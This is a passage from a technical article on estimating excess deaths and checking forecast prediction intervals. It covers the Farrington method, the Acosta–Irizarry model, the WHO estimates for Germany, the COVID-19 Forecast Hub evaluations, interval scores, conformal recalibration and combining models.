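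The revision sets the upper limit at a quantile of the negative binomial distribution with mean λ̂ and variance φ̂λ̂. Salmon and colleagues point out that this plug-in limit ignores the error in both estimates.

### The CDC and EuroMOMO

During the COVID-19 pandemic, the CDC used the Farrington method to estimate excess deaths from weekly totals. For each week, it published the recorded deaths minus the expected deaths. It also published a more conservative estimate, the recorded deaths minus the upper limit of a one-sided 95% prediction interval.

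The upper limit is useful for deciding whether one week is unusual, but not for measuring a long event. Suppose weekly deaths in Massachusetts rise by 4%, or about 51, and stay at that level. Only about a third of weeks would exceed the one-sided upper limit, which is about 68 deaths above the expected count, but the increase would total about 2,600 deaths a year. The CDC stopped updating these estimates in September 2023.

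EuroMOMO, a network of European institutes that monitors mortality, also fits an overdispersed Poisson regression to weekly deaths. It uses only weeks in spring and autumn, when flu and heat waves cause few deaths, and extends a seasonal curve through the rest of the year. Expected deaths then exclude most flu deaths, so deaths in an ordinary flu season count as excess. A model fitted to every week includes an average flu season in its expected deaths, so it can show no excess in a winter when EuroMOMO's model does.

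Current tools include the R package excessmort, which has a version dated December 5, 2025 (RDocumentation, *excessmort*, 2025), and a calculator from the WHO's Western Pacific office. The calculator fits a negative binomial regression with a smooth trend and season, according to *Tool for tracking all-cause mortality and estimating excess mortality*.

### A model for daily deaths

Acosta and Irizarry (2020), in *A Flexible Statistical Framework for Estimating Excess Mortality*, developed the model behind excessmort. It works with daily counts and treats the effect of an event as a smooth curve:

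Yₜ | εₜ ~ Poisson(μₜ [1 + f(t)] εₜ)

μₜ = Nₜ exp[α(t) + s(t) + w(t)]

Here μₜ is the expected count, Nₜ is the population, α(t) is a slow trend, s(t) is a seasonal pattern and w(t) is a day-of-week effect. The event raises deaths by 100 × f(t) percent, so f(t) is zero in normal times. The random factor εₜ has mean 1 and variance σ², and is correlated across nearby days. In normal times the variance of a single day's count is μ + σ²μ², the same as in the negative binomial model with κ = σ².

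Acosta and Irizarry estimate the model in three steps:

1. Fit a quasi-Poisson regression to periods without disasters or epidemics, and use it to calculate expected deaths for all dates.
2. Estimate σ² and the correlations between days from the relative deviations (Yₜ − μ̂ₜ)/μ̂ₜ in a normal period.
3. Estimate f(t) as a spline, using a least-squares method that takes the correlations into account. Multiply f̂(t) by μ̂ₜ and add up the days to get the total excess.

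They set σ to 0.05 in their simulations. With 80 deaths a day, this makes φ only 1 + 0.0025 × 80 = 1.2. But if the correlation between neighbouring days is 0.8 and falls at longer lags, the true standard deviation of a 100-day total is about 1.5 times the estimate from an overdispersed Poisson model with independent days. Acosta and Irizarry found this problem in real data. They fitted three models to deaths of Puerto Ricans aged 75 and over, and compared the forecast and actual totals for random event-free periods of 10, 50 and 100 days. Both the Poisson and the overdispersed Poisson models gave standard errors that were too small, and the model with correlated days did better.

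Smoothing an event's effect makes long, mild events easier to detect. In simulations of a 90-day event that raised deaths by up to 20%, a day-by-day comparison found a run of at least three significant days only 12% of the time. The smooth version, with 12 knots a year, found a run of at least 30 days every time. In simulated data without events, it produced such a run about once every 26 years.

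### Hurricane Maria

Hurricane Maria hit Puerto Rico on September 20, 2017, and cut off electricity, water and medical care for weeks. Acosta and Irizarry estimated that deaths rose by 74% at landfall and stayed above normal for 197 days, with 3,280 excess deaths (95% confidence interval 2,890 to 3,670). When they applied the Farrington method as the CDC used it, deaths exceeded the upper limit in only four consecutive weeks. Those weeks had 796 excess deaths, or 527 by the conservative measure.

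Much of the gap comes from the length of the period. Recorded deaths were above the expected number for six months, and adding up the weekly excess over that whole period would have given a higher total under the Farrington method too. The estimates also used different data. The 3,280 comes from separate models for six age groups, with population figures based on mobile phone records because many people left the island after the storm. If 5% of the population left and about 80 deaths a day were expected, expected deaths over 197 days would fall by about 800, and the excess would rise by as much. With the same population figures as the Farrington method, Acosta and Irizarry's model still showed a significant increase on 151 consecutive days.

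### Massachusetts in 2020

The guide to excessmort uses the same model for weekly deaths in Massachusetts, but without correlation between weeks. From March 21 to June 13, 2020, the state recorded 22,657 deaths against 14,616 expected, an excess of 8,041, or 55%. From March 14, 2020, to September 25, 2021, the excess was 12,273 deaths, or 14% of the 90,746 expected.

The package's standard deviations for these figures are too small. The first, 121, is the plain Poisson value, the square root of 14,616. The second, 352, includes the dispersion factor of 1.36, but neither includes the error in the expected deaths. If the expected count was wrong by 0.8% in every week, the error in the longer total would be 726 deaths, about twice the standard deviation of 352. The actual error could be larger, because 0.8% is the standard error for a week inside the fitted data, and the forecast extends almost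 two years beyond it. The package also warns against including a trend with less than five years of data, and this example has three.

### How the trend decides the answer

A 1% error in expected deaths changes the estimated excess by less than 2% for the first wave in Massachusetts, but by more than 7% for the longer period. When an event raises deaths by only a few percent, the choice of trend can determine whether the estimated excess is above zero.

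The last year before the event has an especially large effect on the forecast. Suppose a mild flu season put 2019 deaths 1% below the underlying trend in a country with about 940,000 deaths a year, roughly the figure for Germany. The table shows how much this lowers the forecasts for 2020 and 2021.

| Method of forecasting | 2020 | 2021 | Expected deaths lost over two years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average of 2015 to 2019 | 0.2% | 0.2% | 3,800 |
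| Straight line through 2015 to 2019 | 0.8% | 1.0% | 16,900 |
| Straight line through 2018 and 2019 only | 2.0% | 3.0% | 47,000 |

The average is least sensitive to an unusual year, but it ignores growth. If deaths rise by 1% a year, the average is about 3% too low for 2020 and 4% too low for 2021, which adds about 66,000 deaths to the estimated excess. A very flexible spline behaves much like the method in the last row, because it follows the final points closely and continues their trend.

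### The WHO estimates for Germany

The World Health Organization (WHO) estimated excess deaths for every country in 2020 and 2021. *Estimating Global and Country-Specific Excess Mortality During the COVID-19 Pandemic* (Knutson, Aleshin-Guendel and colleagues, 2022) describes the method. For countries with monthly data, the researchers fitted a negative binomial regression, usually to the years 2015 to 2019, with one spline for the yearly trend and another for the season. They then extended the trend through 2021.

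Their intervals for excess deaths allow for error in the expected count, but not for the scatter of actual deaths around it. That is reasonable if excess means deaths above the average for a normal year. If it means deaths above the number that would have occurred in 2020 without the pandemic, the intervals are too narrow, because nobody knows whether that winter would have had a bad flu season.

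For Germany, the first estimate was 195,000 excess deaths, with a 95% interval of 161,000 to 229,000. Msemburi, Karlinsky and colleagues (2022), in *The WHO estimates of excess mortality associated with the COVID-19 pandemic*, revised it to 122,000, with an interval of 101,000 to 143,000. The intervals do not overlap, although the actual deaths in 2020 and 2021 were the same for both estimates. The estimates differ by 73,000, which is only about 4% of the deaths expected in Germany over two years.

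The WHO had scaled up the German counts for 2016 to 2018 because it judged them incomplete, which made deaths appear to drop sharply in 2019. The spline extrapolated this drop, so expected deaths were too low. For the revision, Msemburi and colleagues used the unadjusted counts and replaced the spline with a straight line.

They report that the spline and the straight line gave similar results on the unadjusted data, which would make the scaling the main cause. But Ferenci fitted a spline to unadjusted German data and found that it still turned downwards after 2019, while a straight line kept rising. The two spline fits differ in details such as the time scale, so the spline's settings probably matter as much as the choice of a spline.

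Sweden's estimate instead rose from 11,300 to 13,400 after the same two changes. The German figure may have changed again. According to *Reports of deaths are an exaggeration*, a later WHO dataset gives 101,505.

Ferenci then tested the forecasting methods on simulated deaths that resembled Germany's, with a changing trend, seasonal variation, flu waves and heat waves. The methods used simulated data from 2000 to 2019 to forecast deaths from 2020 to 2023. Across 1,000 simulations for each setting, the average of past years was the worst method in almost all cases. A straight line could do very well, but its accuracy depended heavily on the starting year. The WHO method did badly with its original settings and much better with others. The method of Acosta and Irizarry, which uses a straight line when there are fewer than seven years of data, did better than the WHO method but also depended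 on its settings. Ferenci concludes that splines are usable if they are not too flexible, and recommends plotting the data and the forecast before trusting any result.

*Estimating excess mortality in high-income countries during the COVID-19 pandemic* (2023) compares six sets of estimates of yearly excess deaths per million people for 2020 and 2021. Three of the countries are shown here.

| Estimate | Germany | Sweden | Italy |
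|---|---|---|---|
| World Mortality Dataset (Karlinsky and Kobak) | 532 | 479 | 1,412 |
| *The Economist* | 681 | 578 | 1,606 |
| IHME | 1,221 | 874 | 2,179 |
| WHO | 736 | 649 | 1,353 |
| Levitt | 329 | −18 | 973 |
| De Nicola | 25 | −130 | 815 |

Estimates of excess deaths in Germany, a country of 83 million, range from about 4,000 to about 203,000 over the two years. The lowest comes from a method that adjusts for the population's age, which raises expected deaths in an ageing country. Some methods show excess deaths in Sweden and others show none. All of them show many in Italy, although the highest estimate there is 2.7 times the lowest.

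### Several methods in one city

*Conventional and frugal methods of estimating COVID-19-related excess deaths and undercount factors* (Dedhe, Chowkase and colleagues, 2024) applied three statistical models to monthly deaths from 2014 onwards in Pune, an Indian city of about 5 million people. The city recorded 74,289 deaths from March 2020 to December 2021 and attributed 9,093 of them to COVID-19.

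| Model | Expected deaths | Excess deaths |
|---|---|---|
| Average of the same month in 2014 to 2019 | 53,790 | 20,490 |
| Farrington, compared with the upper limit | 65,090 | 9,200 |
| Farrington, compared with the expected count | 54,390 | 19,900 |
| Overdispersed Poisson model from excessmort | 59,110 | 15,180 |

Dedhe and colleagues give 9,200 as the main Farrington estimate and 19,900 as the top of its range. But the 9,200 includes only deaths above the upper limit of the prediction interval, while the other models' estimates include all deaths above the expected number. The comparable Farrington figure is therefore 19,900, almost the same as the simple average. The apparent finding that Pune had hardly any uncounted COVID-19 deaths comes from measuring against the upper limit instead of the expected number, not from the regression.

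The remaining gap, between about 20,000 and 15,180, comes mainly from the trend. Dedhe and colleagues note that the simple average and the Farrington model both assume that deaths stay constant over time, although deaths in Pune had been rising slightly. The excessmort model allows for population growth, and its expected total is 10% above the simple average. That corresponds to growth of about 2.3% a year, because the middle of the pandemic period is about four years after the middle of the baseline.

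They also set negative monthly values to zero. This raises the total, because months below the expected count no longer offset months above it. In a month with no real excess, the average result is then about 0.4 standard deviations above zero.

Two sources outside the death registry gave similar numbers. Families in Pune had filed about 13,000 claims for compensation for COVID-19 deaths, and 280 residents who answered an online survey guessed 18,900 deaths on average. Dedhe and colleagues conclude that the methods agree within their margins of error, but those margins are very wide. The 95% interval for the excessmort estimate runs from 5,990 to 29,090, which is consistent with the official count being too high or missing two-thirds of the deaths.

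## Checking the intervals against outcomes and correcting them

Castle, Doornik and Hendry (2020), in *COVID-19 short-term forecasts Deaths 2020-12-23*, forecast total deaths for the coming week in dozens of countries and US states. Thin green lines on their graphs gave some indication of the uncertainty, but they noted that "we do not know how reliable that is". A forecaster can check the reliability of such intervals by forecasting past dates with the same method and counting how often the outcomes fell inside the intervals. Simulated coverage can't replace this check, because the simulated outcomes come from the fitted model.

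### Forecasting from past dates

Forecasters call this check a rolling evaluation:

1. Pick a series of past dates, such as every Friday, starting when there is enough data to fit the model.
2. For each date, take the data as they stood on that day and repeat all the work, including the treatment of outliers, the choice of trend and the estimate of the extra variance.
3. Forecast each horizon of interest and save the limits of the intervals.
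4. Record whether each count fell inside, above or below its interval, and by how much it missed.
5. Calculate coverage separately for each horizon and season. In an epidemic, also separate the weeks when deaths were rising from the weeks when they were falling.

Old copies of the data matter for step 2 and sometimes for step 4. When the UK added care home deaths to its count in April 2020, Johns Hopkins University revised its whole UK series, while ECDC changed only the latest figure. Castle and colleagues note that they could not compare their earlier UK forecasts with later outcomes because of the revision.

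Measuring the coverage of a 95% interval takes many forecasts. If the true coverage is 90%, a forecaster needs about 185 independent forecasts to have an 80% chance of detecting the shortfall. Forecasts made close together are not independent, since two forecasts of a 14-day total made a day apart share 13 of their 14 days. *COVID-19 Forecasting from U.S. Wastewater Surveillance Data* (2025) has more than 10,000 pairs of forecasts and outcomes, but they come from only 133 weekly dates, and the same national trend affects all the forecasts made on one date, across regions and models.

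With a short record, it helps to check the 50% and 80% intervals as well as the 95% intervals, because more outcomes should fall outside them. Of thirty outcomes, about six should fall outside the 80% intervals, but only one or two outside the 95% intervals.

### The interval score

Coverage ignores the width of the intervals, so a forecaster also needs the interval score, which measures width and misses together. For an interval from l to u and an outcome y, it is

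- u − l, if y is inside the interval
- (u − l) + (2/α)(l − y), if y is below it
- (u − l) + (2/α)(y − u), if y is above it

where α is 1 minus the nominal level, and a lower score is better. Cramer, Ray and colleagues (2022), in *Evaluation of individual and ensemble probabilistic forecasts of COVID-19 mortality*, give the example of a 50% interval from 40 to 60 and an outcome of 30. The width is 20 and the penalty is (2/0.5) × 10 = 40, so the score is 60.

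For a 95% interval, the penalty is 40 points for each death by which the count falls outside the limits. The table gives the scores of three intervals for a day with 1,000 expected deaths. In the last two columns, deaths are assumed to be normally distributed with a standard deviation of 250.

| Interval | Score if 1,030 die | Score if 1,200 die | Average score | Coverage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 938 to 1,062 (plain Poisson) | 124 | 5,644 | 5,870 | 20% |
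| 510 to 1,490 (overdispersed) | 980 | 980 | 1,170 | 95% |
| 0 to 2,000 | 2,000 | 2,000 | 2,000 | almost 100% |

The Poisson interval scores better on a quiet day but much worse on average. The score also gives forecasters no reason to report limits they don't believe. Raising the upper limit by one death always adds 1 to the score and subtracts 40 whenever the count is above the limit, so it improves the average score only if the count is above the limit more than 1 time in 40, or 2.5%.

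Scores grow with the number of deaths, so large places dominate an average. Duerst and Schöley therefore score the logarithms of the counts and interval limits.

### Weekly deaths in 23 countries

Duerst and Schöley ran a rolling evaluation of forecasts of expected weekly deaths in 23 countries. They cut each country's 22 years of data into eight overlapping series, each with five years for fitting the model and two for testing the forecasts. The model was a negative binomial regression with a trend and a seasonal pattern. They compared its intervals with intervals built from the model's past forecast errors. They took those errors from five of the series and tested both kinds of interval on two others. The last series covered the pandemic.

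| 95% intervals | Year | Winter | Spring | Summer | Autumn |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coverage, negative binomial | 93% | 85% | 91% | 95% | 99% |
| Coverage, past errors | 91% | 89% | 89% | 91% | 94% |
| Interval score, negative binomial | 0.365 | 0.553 | 0.376 | 0.287 | 0.248 |
| Interval score, past errors | 0.346 | 0.467 | 0.369 | 0.310 | 0.241 |

The negative binomial intervals were too narrow in winter and too wide in autumn. These errors nearly cancelled, so the intervals look better than the past-error intervals when judged by coverage over the whole year. The negative binomial model has one squared-term coefficient for all seasons, so its intervals are equally wide in percentage terms all year, even though flu makes winter deaths much harder to predict. The past-error intervals had a 5% better interval score over the year and a 16% better score in winter. In summer, the negative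 binomial intervals had both better coverage and a better interval score.

To build the past-error intervals, Duerst and Schöley took the logarithm of the ratio of observed to expected deaths for every test week. They fitted a skewed normal curve to these errors, with a spread and skewness that change over the year. To get the limits, they exponentiated the curve's 2.5% and 97.5% points and multiplied each by the forecast. For example, if the 97.5% point for a January week is 0.12, the upper limit is e^0.12, or about 1.13, times the forecast, so a forecast of 18,000 deaths has an upper limit of about 20,300.

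These errors reflect everything that went wrong in the past forecasts, such as bad flu seasons, heat waves and trends that changed direction, while the negative binomial formula accounts only for scatter around the fitted curve. Surprisingly, the errors barely grew over the two years of each forecast, so the intervals are no wider at week 100 than at week 1.

Intervals that used the raw quantiles of the past errors instead of the fitted curve covered only 86% of weeks, which Duerst and Schöley think may be due to overfitting. Each calendar week in a country had at most ten past errors, too few to show where a 2.5% tail begins.

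The choice of interval affects which weeks count as having unusually high deaths. An excess of 8% to 12% falls outside the negative binomial 95% interval in most countries, whatever the season. With the intervals based on past errors, the excess must be 16% or more in some weeks to fall outside. In France, the chance of at least 10% excess deaths without any unusual event can reach 20% in a winter week but is close to zero in spring.

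The method assumes that future errors will resemble past ones. Duerst and Schöley defend this as the more cautious assumption, since anyone who expects different errors has to explain why. It is reasonable for ordinary mortality with 20 years of data. But the test covers only a few winters, and neighbouring countries often have the same bad flu season, so the winter figures are less certain than they would be if the 23 countries were independent.

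### IHME's daily forecasts in spring 2020

A new epidemic has no such history, and the first widely used forecasts of US deaths had very poor coverage. *Learning as We Go* (Marchant, Samia and colleagues, 2020) compared IHME's 95% intervals for each state's daily deaths with the deaths that Johns Hopkins University recorded. On the four days from March 30 to April 2, the next-day intervals contained the actual count in only 24% to 49% of states.

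Coverage improved when IHME revised the model in April, reaching 100% of states for the next-day forecast of April 17. Marchant and colleagues found that the intervals had become much wider but the central forecasts were no more accurate. After another revision in early May, the intervals narrowed and coverage fell sharply again. The table shows some of the days with poor coverage.

| Day | Days ahead | States inside | States below | States above |
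|---|---|---|---|---|
| Monday, March 30 | 1 | 27% | 47% | 26% |
| Tuesday, March 31 | 1 | 33% | 16% | 51% |
| Saturday, May 2 | 1 | 45% | 47% | 8% |
| Sunday, May 3 | 2 | 33% | 59% | 8% |
| Monday, May 4 | 3 | 23% | 71% | 6% |
| Tuesday, May 5 | 4 | 55% | 25% | 20% |

Marchant and colleagues conclude that the May model systematically overestimated daily deaths. The usual weekend dip in reporting may explain much of the error, since in both months the counts were mostly too low on Monday and recovered on Tuesday. For the May revision, IHME smoothed the data before fitting the model, which removed the weekday pattern from the forecasts but not from the outcomes. Marchant and colleagues object that the resulting intervals resemble confidence intervals for an average, whereas a hospital needs to know the risk on a particular day.

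The May rows also show why a rolling evaluation needs many starting dates. Each horizon appears only once, on a different day of the week, so these rows can't show whether coverage depends on the horizon or the weekday. The initial model's intervals for April 1 contained the count in 43% of states three days ahead, 37% two days ahead and 24% one day ahead. Coverage should not fall as the date approaches, and it probably fell here because the intervals narrowed faster than the errors did.

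### The US COVID-19 Forecast Hub

The CDC and a laboratory at the University of Massachusetts Amherst set up the US COVID-19 Forecast Hub in April 2020 to collect forecasts from many teams. In the largest evaluation of death forecasts, Cramer and colleagues scored 28 models from the Hub on weekly deaths in the 50 states, one to four weeks ahead, over 79 weeks from April 2020 to October 2021.

Their baseline forecast repeats the last week's count and bases its uncertainty on past weekly changes. Their ensemble combines the forecasts of all eligible teams. The table shows the weighted interval score relative to the baseline's. This score combines intervals at 11 levels from 10% to 98%.

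| Model | Coverage of 95% intervals | Relative score |
|---|---|---|
| Forecast Hub ensemble | 90% | 0.61 |
| UMass-MechBayes | 93% | 0.63 |
| Karlen-pypm | 86% | 0.64 |
| IHME-SEIR | 59% | 0.79 |
| Baseline | 88% | 1.00 |
| UCLA-SuEIR | 31% | 1.37 |

None of the 28 models had intervals that covered 95% of outcomes, and half of the models covered less than 80%. The simple baseline had better coverage than all but three models, but 18 models had lower (better) scores than the baseline because their forecasts were closer to the outcomes.

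IHME's later model scored better than the baseline even though its coverage was only 59%. This can happen because nine of the 11 intervals have a level of 90% or lower, so the combined score depends mostly on accuracy near the centre of the forecast. Someone who plans for the worst case should check the upper limit's coverage separately.

Four-week forecasts had about 76% more error than one-week forecasts. For the two teams that forecast 20 weeks ahead, error was about three to four times as large at 20 weeks as at one week. Coverage changed little between one and four weeks for most models, so their intervals widened about as fast as their errors grew. Eleven models beat the baseline one week ahead, and 19 beat it four weeks ahead.

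The averages don't show how the forecasts performed in the periods that mattered most. Models generally predicted too few deaths while deaths were rising and too many while they were falling. During the Delta wave in Florida and the late 2020 wave in North Dakota, the ensemble's 95% intervals contained less than 80% of outcomes. In Louisiana and Michigan they contained 95% or more, but only because they were very wide.

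### Evaluations from 2025 and 2026

Recent evaluations, mostly of outcomes other than deaths, also found good average coverage but problems at turning points. In *Evaluation of short-term multi-target respiratory forecasts over winter 2024-25 in England* (August 2026), the 90% intervals for hospital admissions often contained close to 90% of outcomes, but coverage for influenza dropped in mid-November when admissions rose earlier than expected. The forecasts in *Ensemble forecasts of COVID-19 activity to support Australia's pandemic response* (April 2026) were generally close to the data, but they were poor at timing turning points and predicted peaks that were too high. In the examples from 2022, the actual peaks were still inside the intervals.

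*Synthetic method of analogues for emerging infectious disease forecasting* (2025) uses data from the US Forecast Hub. On average, the coverage of its intervals was close to nominal, but intervals with levels of 80% and above covered slightly too few outcomes.

Deaths are easier to forecast than most of these outcomes because they follow infections by weeks. *The United States COVID-19 Forecast Hub dataset* reports that in September 2021 the hub's main ensemble stopped forecasting cases more than one week ahead and hospital admissions more than 14 days ahead, because those forecasts were unreliable. The ensemble continued to forecast deaths four weeks ahead. *Assessing the performance of real-time epidemic forecasts* reports a similar limit for Ebola in part of Sierra Leone in 2014–15, where the best forecasts were well calibrated up to two or three weeks ahead and deteriorated rapidly after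 that.

### How much the variance assumption can fix

The models in these evaluations differ in many ways. *Count Data Time Series Modelling in Julia* (Stapper, 2021) offers a cleaner comparison, because two of its models have the same coefficients and differ only in the variance. Stapper forecast daily COVID-19 infections in Limburg-Weilburg, a German district, from recent infections there and in neighbouring districts. The first forecast used 322 days of data and covered the next seven days. Stapper then added one day of data at a time, making 99 forecasts in all.

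The 95% Poisson intervals contained 46.5% to 50.5% of outcomes, depending on the horizon, while the quasi-Poisson intervals contained 97% at every horizon. The two forecasts had almost identical typical errors, so the added variance accounts for nearly all of the gain in coverage. Stapper's quasi-Poisson model is close to the gamma-multiplier model, since it combines Poisson coefficients with a variance that has a squared term.

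The intervals from a full negative binomial regression covered 98% to 99% of outcomes, and its forecasts were slightly less accurate. The intervals may have been wider than necessary, but Stapper does not report an interval score that would show whether they were.

Adding variance helps much less when the trend is wrong. Møller, Weedon-Fekjær and Haldorsen (2005), in *Empirical evaluation of prediction intervals for cancer incidence*, used data from 1958 to 1987 to forecast new cancer cases in the five Nordic countries for 1993 to 1997. Their Poisson regression included a dispersion factor, and their intervals allowed for error in the coefficients. Only 104 of the 200 nominal 95% intervals contained the actual number of cases.

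| Cases per year at the time of the forecast | Coverage |
|---|---|
| 70 or fewer | 84% |
| 71 to 230 | 52% |
| 231 to 555 | 46% |
| More than 555 | 26% |

Coverage fell as the counts grew because random scatter shrinks in percentage terms, while the error from a wrong trend does not. For a five-year total, Poisson scatter alone puts the limits about 10% either side of the forecast at 70 cases a year, but only 4% at 555 cases a year. Møller and colleagues report that ten-year forecasts of this kind missed by 10% to 15% on average, whatever the method. With a dispersion factor, the limits still narrow in percentage terms as the counts grow. A squared term in the variance stops this, but if the forecaster estimates it from scatter around the fitted trend, the limits still don't allow for a change in the trend.

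A bootstrap was also used to check whether the formula was at fault. For lung cancer among Danish women, the formula gave an interval of 32.6 to 36.8 for the incidence rate and the bootstrap gave 32.7 to 36.7, but the actual rate was outside both. A forecast of national deaths is more like this case than like cancer in Iceland, where the numbers were small and coverage was 88%.

### Widening the intervals by a factor

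The simplest correction multiplies the width of every interval by a constant. A forecaster can find this constant from past discrepancy ratios, as Møller and colleagues call them. Each ratio is the distance from the forecast to the outcome divided by the distance from the forecast to the interval's limit on the same side. A ratio of 2 means the interval had to be twice as wide to reach the outcome. The 95th percentile of past ratios is the factor that would have given 95% coverage.

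If the errors are normal, an interval's coverage determines how much wider it needs to be. A nominal 95% interval that covers 90% of outcomes needs to be 1.19 times as wide, and one that covers 59% needs to be 2.4 times as wide. For the most common cancers, where coverage was 26%, the interval needs to be almost 6 times as wide.

Estimating a constant factor requires past forecasts at the same horizon, and the correction fails if the error in the width varies. By the same calculation, the negative binomial intervals of Duerst and Schöley should be 1.36 times as wide in winter but only 0.76 times as wide in autumn, so a single factor can't correct both seasons. A constant factor also doesn't correct a forecast that is always too low, because it widens both sides of the interval when only the upper limit needs to move.

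Rumack, Tibshirani and Rosenfeld (2022), in *Recalibrating probabilistic forecasts of epidemics*, use a more flexible correction. For each past forecast, they find the percentile of the forecast distribution at which the outcome fell. If the forecasts are well calibrated, these percentiles are spread evenly between 0 and 100. If too many are near 100, the upper part of the distribution needs to be stretched. The correction reliably improved the accuracy and calibration of 27 influenza forecasters. It adjusts every part of the distribution, so it needs more past forecasts than a single correction factor does.

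### Conformal prediction

Conformal prediction also uses past errors, and guarantees coverage without assuming a distribution for the counts. Suppose a forecaster has n past errors and makes the interval just wide enough to cover the largest one. If the next error is exchangeable with the past ones, it is equally likely to have any rank among the n + 1 errors, so the chance that it is the largest, and therefore outside the interval, is 1/(n + 1).

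*Curating a COVID-19 data repository and forecasting county-level death counts* (2020) describes intervals of this kind for total deaths in US counties. Each interval extended above and below the forecast by the largest percentage error of the last five days. With five errors, the theoretical coverage is 5/6 (83%), though *Seven Principles for Rapid-Response Data Science* (2021), by the same group, gives it as around 80%. In counties with at least 10 deaths, actual coverage averaged 87.9%.

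A 95% interval needs at least 19 past errors by the same rule, and 39 if each limit should have its own 97.5% guarantee. This is a problem in an epidemic because, for daily forecasts made 14 days ahead, the 19 most recent errors come from forecasts made 14 to 32 days ago, when deaths may have been falling instead of rising. Using only five errors keeps them recent but lowers the coverage.

The errors are not really exchangeable either, because forecasts made on successive days share most of their data and errors tend to grow when a wave begins. *Forecasting infectious disease prevalence with associated uncertainty using neural networks* (2024) leaves out conformal prediction because each epidemic season is different, which makes exchangeability doubtful. Expected deaths have many years of similar seasons, so their errors are much closer to exchangeable.

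### Correcting the limits as outcomes arrive

Online conformal methods avoid the exchangeability condition by adjusting the limits after every outcome. To correct an upper limit with a target of 97.5%, the forecaster chooses a step size η and adds a correction, initially zero, to the limit. The correction rises by 0.975η after a miss (an outcome above the limit) and falls by 0.025η after a hit. With a step size of 200 deaths, a miss adds 195 to the correction and a hit subtracts 5, so it takes 39 hits to undo one miss. The correction therefore settles only when one outcome in 40 is above the limit.

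Ding, Gibbs and Tibshirani (2025), in *Calibrated Multi-Level Quantile Forecasting*, applied a version of this to the US Forecast Hub's death forecasts. Correcting each limit separately put the limits in an impossible order on 87% of dates, such as the 60% limit falling below the 50% limit. Their method puts the published limits back in order and keeps a separate running correction for each one. In one example, a team's one-week forecasts for California had been too low and too narrow, and the corrected ones were close to perfectly calibrated. Across their experiments, calibration improved significantly with little change in the average score.

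The guarantee holds even if the epidemic changes completely, as long as the errors of the original forecasts stay below some bound, but it applies only to the long-run average. For a single limit, the actual and intended coverage after T forecasts differ by at most (R + η)/(ηT), where R is the largest possible error of the uncorrected limit. With R = 1,000 deaths, η = 200 and 79 weekly forecasts, the difference could be as large as 7.6 percentage points, so an upper limit meant to fail 2.5% of the time could fail 10% of the time. Reducing the maximum difference to one point would take 600 weeks.

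The method could also miss every week of a wave and still reach its target coverage on average by covering more of the quiet weeks. Delay makes this problem worse, because a forecaster learns the error of a four-week forecast only after four weeks. Ding and colleagues show that the bound on the coverage error grows with the delay. Larger correction steps make the intervals adapt faster, but their limits then fluctuate more.

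*Conformal PID Control for Time Series Prediction* (2023) adds a second model that predicts the error four weeks ahead from the past forecasts, cases and deaths of all 50 states. In California, this corrected the ensemble's repeated underprediction in the winter of 2020–21. The other states' data helped because most states had their winter wave at about the same time. A forecaster with only a single national series doesn't have such data.

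For daily deaths, it makes sense to correct the interval's width in standard deviations rather than in deaths, because a correction of 200 deaths learned at the peak would be far too large when 50 people are dying a day.

### Combining several models

The methods above all start from one model and can't improve its central forecast much, but combining models can. When two models err in opposite directions, averaging their forecasts partly cancels the errors. For the June 1 total, the average of the fifth-degree forecast by Kim and colleagues and the flat-line baseline is about 500 deaths too low, although each missed by thousands. For July 16, the average is about 2,500 too high, which is better than the polynomial but worse than the flat line.

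The newest evidence on how many models to combine comes from Becker, Sherratt and colleagues (2026), in *The influence of ensemble size and composition on the performance*. They took weekly forecasts of COVID-19 deaths and cases from five European countries between March 2021 and March 2022 and built every possible combination of models that had enough forecasts in common. Most of the improvement came from increasing the number of models from two to four. With few exceptions, combinations of at least four models beat a baseline that repeated the last week's count.

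Becker and colleagues also built ensembles from the three, five, eight or ten models with the best scores over the previous four weeks. These did not consistently beat an unweighted median of all the models, which takes the median of the models' lower limits as its lower limit, and likewise for the upper limits. For deaths, the selected ensembles were more often worse. Mixing different types of model did not clearly help either. They recommend combining about four to six models with an unweighted median.

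Combining intervals by taking the median of their lower limits and the median of their upper limits may not reflect disagreement between models. If three models give intervals of 700 to 900, 900 to 1,100 and 1,200 to 1,400 deaths, the combined interval is 900 to 1,100, which leaves out the ranges given by the other two models. To include that disagreement, a forecaster can pool simulated counts from the three models and take the quantiles of the pool, which gives an interval of about 700 to 1,400.

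Combining models also fails when they all make the same mistake, which is most likely at a turning point. The US ensemble's worst four-week forecasts came in early December 2020, during the winter surge, and 15 of the 26 other models did better that week. A combination of regressions fitted to the same past deaths would be at least as vulnerable, because none would have information about infections that had not yet led to deaths.
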